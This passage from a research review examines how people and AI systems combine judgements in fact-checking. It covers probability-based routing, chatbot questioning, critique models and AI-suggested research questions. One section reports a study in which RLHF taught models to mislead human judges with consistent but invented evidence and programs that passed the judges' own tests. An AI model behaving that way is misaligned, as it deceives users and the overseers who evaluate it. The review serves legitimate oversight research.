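
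- automate if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x);
- otherwise, show x to a person.

Overall accuracy is the larger of V(x) and max(x, 1 − x), averaged over all claims. The organiser doesn't need to know why people respond to the AI as they do, because V(x) includes the effects of their knowledge, effort and mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. To get x, the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "true" and "false" as the next word, then adjusted the result to match how often such statements were true. Participants saw x and a link to a Google search, and entered their own probability. After each statement, they learned whether it was true. They earned 35 cents for every correct judgement and could win a further $20.

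The table applies the rule to four values of x.

| AI's probability that the claim is true | Person's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy of the better automatic label | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | Label it false |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Ask a person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Ask a person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | Label it true |

When the AI gives a claim a 0.5 probability of being true, its judgment is no better than a coin toss, and asking a person raises accuracy by 12 points. At a probability of 0.81, asking a person lowers accuracy by 2 points compared with labelling the claim true. The estimated accuracy curves for people and the AI cross at about 0.33 and 0.69, so people should get the claims between those values.

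A person who combined all the information correctly would never do worse than the automatic label, because they could follow the AI whenever it was more likely to be right than their own research. Where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), people must therefore be giving the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own evidence.

### Exact or rounded probabilities

The organiser might also show people something vaguer than x. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on the shape of V(x). Suppose half of the claims have x = 0.24 and half have x = 0.81. If people see these figures, they are right on 73% of the first half and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they see only the average, 0.525, for every claim, they are right on about 63%.

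Precise figures never reduce accuracy if the curve V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. The measured curve was close to convex. If confident figures had made people much lazier, the curve could have had another shape, and hiding some of the AI's information would then have helped.

Where the curve is nearly straight, giving people less precise figures does almost no harm. Agarwal and colleagues used this to design a three-level signal that showed people 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on whether the AI's probability was low, medium or high.

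### Five policies compared

In September 2024, the researchers tested their predictions on 2,000 new participants. Each judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. The time in the table is the average over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
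| People decide, with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide, with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| Confident cases automated, people see the exact probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Confident cases automated, people get no individual probabilities for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |

The predictions, made from the July data, were all within 1.6 points of the results. The method underestimated how well people did without an AI figure, probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also a little easier for people. V(x) depends only on the displayed probability, so it doesn't account for this difference in difficulty.

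Automating the cases where the AI was confident was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case after seeing the AI's exact probability, and it took less than half the human time. GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, 1.6 points less than the best policy, so people still improved accuracy.

Once the organiser had automated the confident cases, showing people the AI's probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The probability was most useful on the claims that did not need a person. When GPT-4o rated a statement as probably false, people were right 61% of the time without its probability and 73% with the three-level signal. For statements it rated as probably true, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. In the middle range, the probability was of little use to people.

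Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether first asking people for a probability and then combining it with the AI's using a statistical formula would do better than routing. The best formula they found scored 75.3%, hardly more than the 74.9% from routing.

### Too much weight on one's own evidence

People could have given the AI's probability too little weight because they distrusted it or because they trusted their own research too much. Their answers point to overconfidence, since they were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true.

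To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how people combine evidence. They used odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If half of all claims are true and the AI's evidence is independent of the person's, the person should multiply the AI's odds by their own. In a simple version of the model, participants behaved as if they had raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6 before multiplying them, when both powers should have been 1.

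Suppose the AI gives a claim a 75% chance of being true, which is odds of 3, and a person's own search suggests a 30% chance, which is odds of 3/7. Multiplying them gives odds of 9/7, or a 56% chance, so the person should answer "true". With the measured weights, the odds are

3^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 ≈ 0.62

which is a 38% chance, and the person answers "false".

According to the researchers' fuller model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their use of the AI's figure would raise it by only 0.1. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. The relative gains may also differ for experts. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings.

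Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's probabilities would make people follow it more only until they noticed the exaggeration. After that, people would learn less from the figures, and accuracy would be slightly lower than if the probabilities were reported unchanged.

### Less effort on confident cases

People also put less effort into checking when the AI seemed sure. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement with x = 1 than on one with x = 0.5. They were less likely to open the search link or use other sources.

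Lower effort had a surprisingly small effect on the quality of people's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, for statements the AI rated very likely to be false, seeing the AI's figure made people's own evidence point to the right answer 2.7 points less often. Across all statements, the drop was only 0.1 points. Lower effort therefore explains little of the loss on cases where the AI was confident, though it might matter more where careful reading makes a bigger difference.

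### The same rule with a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model. To see how the best policy changes with a better one, Agarwal and colleagues collected probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for 5,000 of the statements. They combined these probabilities with the V(x) they had measured in July 2024 and did not run a new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
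|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but this would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. Most of these statements have probabilities near the edge of the range in which people beat the AI, so asking a person makes little difference. Having people judge every statement would lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

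The true gain could be larger or smaller. Statements that a strong model is unsure about even with web search may also be unusually hard for people, in which case the old V(x) is too high. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the dataset's label, and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. The model is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, and bad labels may cause some of the uncertainty that sends statements to people.

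### Why people relied too little in one study and too much in another

Agarwal and colleagues found that people would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it too often when it was wrong. The same people can make both mistakes. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, for example, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations missed most of its errors and also rejected some of its right answers.

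The two studies also found the problem on different claims. Agarwal and colleagues found the losses on claims where the AI was confident. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance on sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 62%, a range in which the V(x) rule would also leave the decision to people. On sentences where their AI was more confident, it was more accurate alone than people were with any of the aids, the same pattern as with V(x).

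What people saw probably matters too. People who see only a confidence figure of 57% get no reasons and can tell that the AI can't settle the question. An AI with the same low confidence can still write a fluent explanation for one side. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study also knew that the AI's figures were calibrated, and they learned the right answer after every claim. Jain and colleagues describe no such feedback during their task.

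Berger and colleagues found some evidence that feedback helps people work with an AI. They compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. In studies that gave people explanations but not the right answers, people with AI performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two. In studies that gave both, they performed 0.30 standard deviations above it, though this second figure is uncertain and could be zero. The studies also differed in other ways, and none compared groups with and without feedback.

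Even with feedback, participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues still put too much weight on their own evidence. The feedback may have taught them how far to trust the AI but not how far to trust themselves. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give people either a probability alone or a reasoned verdict on the same claims, with and without feedback.

In both studies, knowing which way the AI leaned added little to people's overall accuracy on low-confidence claims. Quotations gave people new information, which may be why they helped, at least at first.

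### The pattern across 106 experiments

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination was 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI alone beat people, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI. One set of experiments in the review used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

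| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This would help explain why routing can work even when the AI is better overall. Routing gives people the claims they check better than the AI does, as in the first experiments by Jain and colleagues, and leaves the AI to handle claims on which people would mostly change right answers to wrong ones.

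In over 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was 0.22 better than that of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be negative.

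Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, they did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

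## Questioning the AI compared with reading a fixed explanation

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could read the AI's output but not reply to it. Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions, and the answers may expose a mistake that a single explanation would have hidden, or may make that mistake more convincing.

### What questions can reveal, and what they cost

Suppose a chatbot says that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and is the county's oldest steel bridge. The reader can ask for a source, which gives them something outside the conversation to check. They can test a weak point in the claim by asking whether it includes footbridges. They can also start a new conversation and ask which steel bridge is the county's oldest, without mentioning the Harrow Bridge. If the chatbot names a footbridge from 1927, at least one of its answers is wrong.

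Asking again in a new conversation is a better test because the chatbot's earlier answer can't influence its reply. But agreement between conversations is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that learned a false claim in training may repeat it however the reader words the question.

People seem to give repeated answers too much weight. In the small think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. Follow-up questions did not make them more accurate, and in 9 of 13 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it.

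A chatbot can answer the particular doubt a reader raises, which a fixed explanation cannot. But questioning takes time, and each reply gives the AI another chance to persuade the reader. The chatbot may also change its answer too easily when challenged, so a changed answer does not prove that the first one was wrong.

### An early success with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable AI by questioning it. They used a chatbot from Anthropic that was far weaker than 2026 models. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, the collection of questions about long stories also used in the debate experiments. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too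 little to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot, then a different 100 without it, and learned the right answer after each question.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

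The best method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used a scoring model to pick one version. People who questioned the model still beat this method by about 10 points on both sets, which is a clear case of complementarity.

The figures cover only four people per set. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model. Leaving these people out made it harder to observe cases where the chatbot did not help.

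Participants described several ways of questioning the chatbot. On MMLU, some asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Others turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, participants asked the chatbot for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, or searched the story for an unusual word the chatbot had used.

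People also became too sure of their answers on MMLU. Their average confidence rose from 54% without the chatbot to 80% with it, which was higher than their accuracy. When the researchers combined the four people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

The results show that access to the chatbot helped. They don't show that people needed to question it, because no group in this experiment read a fixed explanation.

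### Fewer questions before correct answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered wrongly (p = .013). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

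These correlations suggest a simpler explanation for the success on MMLU, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The correlations do not show that questioning made anyone less accurate, because people probably ask more about harder questions.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. If people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score k + (1 − k)/4. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%. If they take the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, they score

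0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The measured score was 75.4%, very close to the calculated one. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognise when they know an answer and that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't.

The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the model answers a share m of questions correctly, people using the strategy beat it by k(1 − m). With k at 43%, the advantage is 18 points over a model that is right 57.2% of the time, but only 4 points over one that is right 90% of the time. The advantage would be even smaller if the better model already knew most of what people know.

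Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on QuALITY. People had not read the story, so they could not know the answers in advance. But they could check the chatbot's quotations against the text, so the conversation led them to evidence they could use without trusting the chatbot.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few people could answer from memory. Each of 192 people got one question on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. An extended version of the paper describes the experiment in detail (Recchia and colleagues, 2025).

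Participants first answered on their own and then questioned GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. The instructions recommended the techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Half of the people also read a one-turn AI debate before the chat. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on every question beforehand, and they gave each person four questions, of which it had answered exactly three correctly.

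| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People after a chat | 69% |
| People after a one-turn debate and a chat | 73% |

Chatting helped people a good deal, but those who only chatted did worse than they would have by copying the model's direct answers (p = .003). People who also read the debate were not clearly less accurate than the model, nor clearly more accurate than people who only chatted. They did do better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

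Each of the 192 people had exactly one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so their final answers must also have been wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

In 40 of the 72 successes, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them. Questioning therefore clearly helped on about one in five of the questions the model had got wrong. The other 32 successes did not come from good questioning. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat after choosing the wrong one before, and it may also have switched from right to wrong in other chats. The remaining 12 had causes such as a slip in entering the answer or a lucky guess.

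Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently. Participants in the study could not look anything up, so they had no other way to test a consistent answer.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could learn from people's questioning. They showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's approach on 72 new questions. One person's unusually long conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchange helped because it made the model reconsider its first answer, not because the person had found a better way to judge its claims. Newer models that already reason at length may gain less from such prompting.

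Like the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, this one had no group with a fixed explanation. Both groups could chat with the AI, and they differed only in whether they also read the debate.

### How people put the question

A person who chats with an AI also decides what information it receives. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied this on a larger scale, with 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The chatbot did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to type it in or describe it. They used either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

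In mathematics, people with GPT-4o were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than GPT-4o given the full question. Across all subjects, GPT-4o on its own scored 25 points higher than Llama. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot immediately, and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves.

The accuracy gap between the stronger and weaker models narrowed for two reasons. People sometimes left out information, which made the stronger model less accurate, and they sometimes noticed mistakes, which the weaker model made more often. An AI fact-checker that writes a fixed explanation avoids the first problem because it receives the whole claim. Chang and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment does not show which form of help is better.

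### The same explanations with and without conversation

To measure the effect of the conversation itself, researchers have to give two groups the same information and let only one discuss it. Khan and colleagues came close to this in their debate experiments, where questioning a consultant or debaters made little difference to judges' accuracy.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared several ways of presenting an AI's reasons to people deciding whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Like fact-checking, this task requires a yes-or-no judgement using advice that may be wrong. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice.

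One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most, or the smallest change that would reverse the AI's decision. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. The fourth group's chatbot also referred to the reasons people had given for their own first decision. A fifth group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which picked the relevant explanation and rephrased it.

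| | Accuracy | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Accepted right advice after a wrong answer | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 |

The dashboard and the basic scripted chat drew on the same five methods, so they differ mainly in interaction. The chat took 18 minutes longer, with no clear change in accuracy or in either kind of reliance. The comparison is imperfect because people with the dashboard also chose what to look at, rather than reading a fixed text, and the chatbot required people to view at least two explanations per applicant.

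People who used the free chat gave up right answers much more readily than people with the dashboard, a difference too large to be chance. They were also worse at identifying which facts the AI had relied on. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand a system better than they do. The researchers added the free-chat group after planning the rest of the study. Because GPT-4 wrote its own text in the free chat, the results cannot separate the effect of its wording from that of free questioning.

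An experiment closer to fact-checking found a similar drawback. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), 894 people in the United States and India got political information either from a chatbot or as a fixed list with the same content. Those who used the chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true information from false. Because both groups got the same content, this is better evidence about the effect of conversation than the GPT-4 result.

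### When the AI asks the questions

An AI can also ask a question instead of giving an explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. For an invented statement such as "Crime rose after the new mayor took office, so the mayor caused it," an ordinary AI explanation might be that the argument is flawed because one event can follow another without being caused by it. The alternative turned the same point into a question, such as "If one event follows another, does it follow that the first caused the second?"

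People recognised flawed statements more often with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback, even though the explanations came from a system that was always right. People would have done best by following it. The questions may have worked better because they made people think through the argument.

The comparison presents the same point in a different form, as a question that leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. It does not test a conversation in which the reader can question the AI. The task also suits this approach unusually well, because a reader can find a logical flaw in the statement itself. A question like "How many moons does Neptune have?" does not help someone who doesn't know the answer and has no source to consult. Because the system was always right, the experiment does not show what happens when an AI asks a misleading question.

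Jaidka and colleagues tested letting people question an AI about factual claims, in an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The claims were false captions on genuine photographs. One photograph showed a 2020 rally in Amish Ohio, but its caption claimed that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Participants got no correction, links only, a fixed written explanation, or a chatbot.

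The chatbot, which ran on a Llama model from 2024, followed a five-step script. It asked people whether the picture matched the caption, whether the evidence matched the caption, where the claim came from and what other evidence there was. It gave its verdict only in the last step. Logged conversations averaged 3.4 messages, which suggests that many people stopped before the verdict.

The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones more than the links or the written explanation did. The gain was only about 0.1 standard deviations (p = .023), which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. All three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by similar amounts.

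Even this small gain may not come from the conversation, because the chatbot also differed from the written explanation in content and order. A cleaner test would give some people the chatbot and others the transcripts of those conversations.

The gain also did not last. When participants judged claims without help a week later, the chatbot group's performance had declined relative to that of people who had never seen a correction, most clearly in India and Singapore. In India this happened even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The decline was smallest for people who had seen only links. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a conversation leads people to trust the verdict without learning how to check a claim themselves, even when the script takes them through each step.

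## Help from the model being checked and help from independent sources

Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim can ask the same chatbot to check it, ask another model, or read documents that neither model wrote. These sources differ in how likely they are to contain the same error, and a source that repeats the error can't help the person find it.

### Why the origin of an aid matters

If a chatbot learned in training the false claim that the Harrow Bridge is the county's oldest steel bridge, it will probably repeat the error when a reader asks it to review the claim. If the reader asks for evidence, it may quote a leaflet that supports its answer and leave out the record of the 1927 footbridge, which contradicts it. Training may also encourage the chatbot to defend its answers, because developers reward text that raters like, and raters may prefer a convincing defence of an answer to a list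 of its weak points.

A second model has not already given an answer that could bias its check, but it may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. Documents are more likely to contain information the first model lacks, but they are less independent if that model chooses them or suggests what to search for. A false web page may also be the source of the first model's error.

In an invented example, a model is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false claims, and a reader compares its verdicts with those of a second source that is also right on 80.

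| Errors the two sources share | Claims on which they agree | Right when they agree | Model's errors that the second source contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 68 | 94% | 16 of 20 |
| Half | 80 | 87.5% | 10 of 20 |
| All | 100 | 80% | 0 of 20 |

The second source is equally accurate in every row, but its agreement is much weaker evidence when it shares the model's errors. Readers rarely know how many errors two sources share, and sometimes they don't know where an aid comes from. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, for example, participants expected explanations from "a different AI", but the same model wrote both the explanations and the entries they were checking.

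A model can still help check its own work, because noticing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. For example, a model that leaves an important detail out of a summary may find the omission when someone asks what is missing.

### Critiques from the model that wrote the answer

OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story about "King Steve" as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the story is set in the video game Minecraft.

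In the main experiment, people read summaries and listed as many flaws as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit. People found flaws in 54% of the summaries written by the same model when they had no critiques, and in 78% when they did. Their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

People who see more criticism may simply complain more, so the researchers also tested flaws they knew to be real. They asked people to write misleading summaries and describe the flaw hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The summary writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid (73% without the critiques and 71% with them), so the extra criticisms were not mostly spurious.

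However, people wrote these misleading summaries, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. For the model's own summaries, the researchers had no list of real flaws to compare with. So the best evidence that the critiques improved accuracy comes from errors the reviewing model had not made.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques revealed every flaw it could detect. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of the probability that an answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, with people judging whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was.

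For summaries, the model's estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The model could thus sometimes detect a poor summary without producing a useful criticism of it. Critiques worked better than the estimate for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. Still, the absence of a serious criticism does not show that the model rates the answer highly.

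### Critics trained on known mistakes

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a stronger critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. It belonged to the GPT-4 family and started from the same partly trained model as the ChatGPT versions in the study, so it was closely related to the model it reviewed but had different final training.

To create training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the developers trained CriticGPT to produce critiques that would get high ratings. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it or only sounded expert.

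One program in the paper was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so files in "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness and suggested a safer check.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases when the code contained errors that ChatGPT had made itself. These people had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the specialised code libraries.

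CriticGPT also reported trivial or non-existent problems much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and edited it, they reported about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and fewer false ones, though still more false ones than people working without it. The researchers could make the critiques longer or shorter, but longer critiques reported more invented bugs as well as more real ones.

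In another test, they ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second person re-rating "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

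The contrast between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average, and reviewers may have accepted some false criticisms. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer found no problem that serious, so a person who believed every warning would often have been misled. A programmer can test a reported bug by running the code, but a reader may need to do a good deal of research to reject a false criticism of a historical claim.

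Later work suggests that a model that writes good answers does not necessarily write good criticism. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could solve the same problems from scratch.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores usually come from a second model, called a reward model, that predicts human ratings. If raters miss certain kinds of error, the reward model tends to miss them too, and training can make those errors more common.

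Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

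They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The reading judges had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
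|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely improved, so a developer who looked only at approval would have overestimated their progress. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

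After training, the models' errors were harder to see. Before training, the reading model's arguments for one option sometimes ended up supporting the other. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. One argument included made-up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and a judge commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had only ChatGPT's explanations caught its errors mostly by noticing contradictions, so this kind of training can remove the cue they relied on most.

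The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote, although they could fail many of the official ones. They were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT partly address this problem, because they give raters a known error to judge against.

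These models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings. Later experiments on preference training by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this result, although their raters were mostly AI models.

### Research questions from the model under review

A model can also suggest what people should look up. This might combine the strengths of both sources, since the model can identify the facts its answer depends on and the evidence comes from elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, where participants could search the web, unlike the people who chatted with GPT-3.5 in the preliminary study.

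The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer with reasons from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which they were told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

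About half of the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Everyone then revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final probability.

One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each word, which could answer the question. It also suggested looking for other ways to express the sentence, which would not help in choosing between the two.

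| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and own research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and own research | 73% |

The research questions made no clear difference (p = .19). The experiment had over 50 people per group and 48 answers from each person, so a benefit of much more than one point is unlikely. After about 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers.

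The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, people with the research questions scored slightly lower than those without (72% and 74%, p = .027). In the second, which had only 39 people, the scores were 75% and 74%. People in the second wave earned a bonus for correct answers and could stop once they had reached a conclusion. These changes or chance might explain why the disadvantage disappeared.

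### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

After doing their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where they had more to gain from being right. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what a person already believes. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right.

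How much such a search should raise someone's confidence depends on how often it would also turn up apparent support for a wrong answer. In terms of odds,

odds after research = odds before × (chance of finding support if the answer is right / chance of finding support if it is wrong)

GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so before any research the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Suppose people find apparent support for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Finding support then raises the odds only to 3 × 0.9/0.8 ≈ 3.4, a probability of 77%. If people found support for only 30% of wrong answers, finding it would raise the odds to 9, a probability of 90%.

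Many research questions have this weakness. A reader who looks up when the Harrow Bridge opened will confirm the date whether or not an older steel bridge exists. Asking whether the county had any steel footbridges before 1931 is a much better test.

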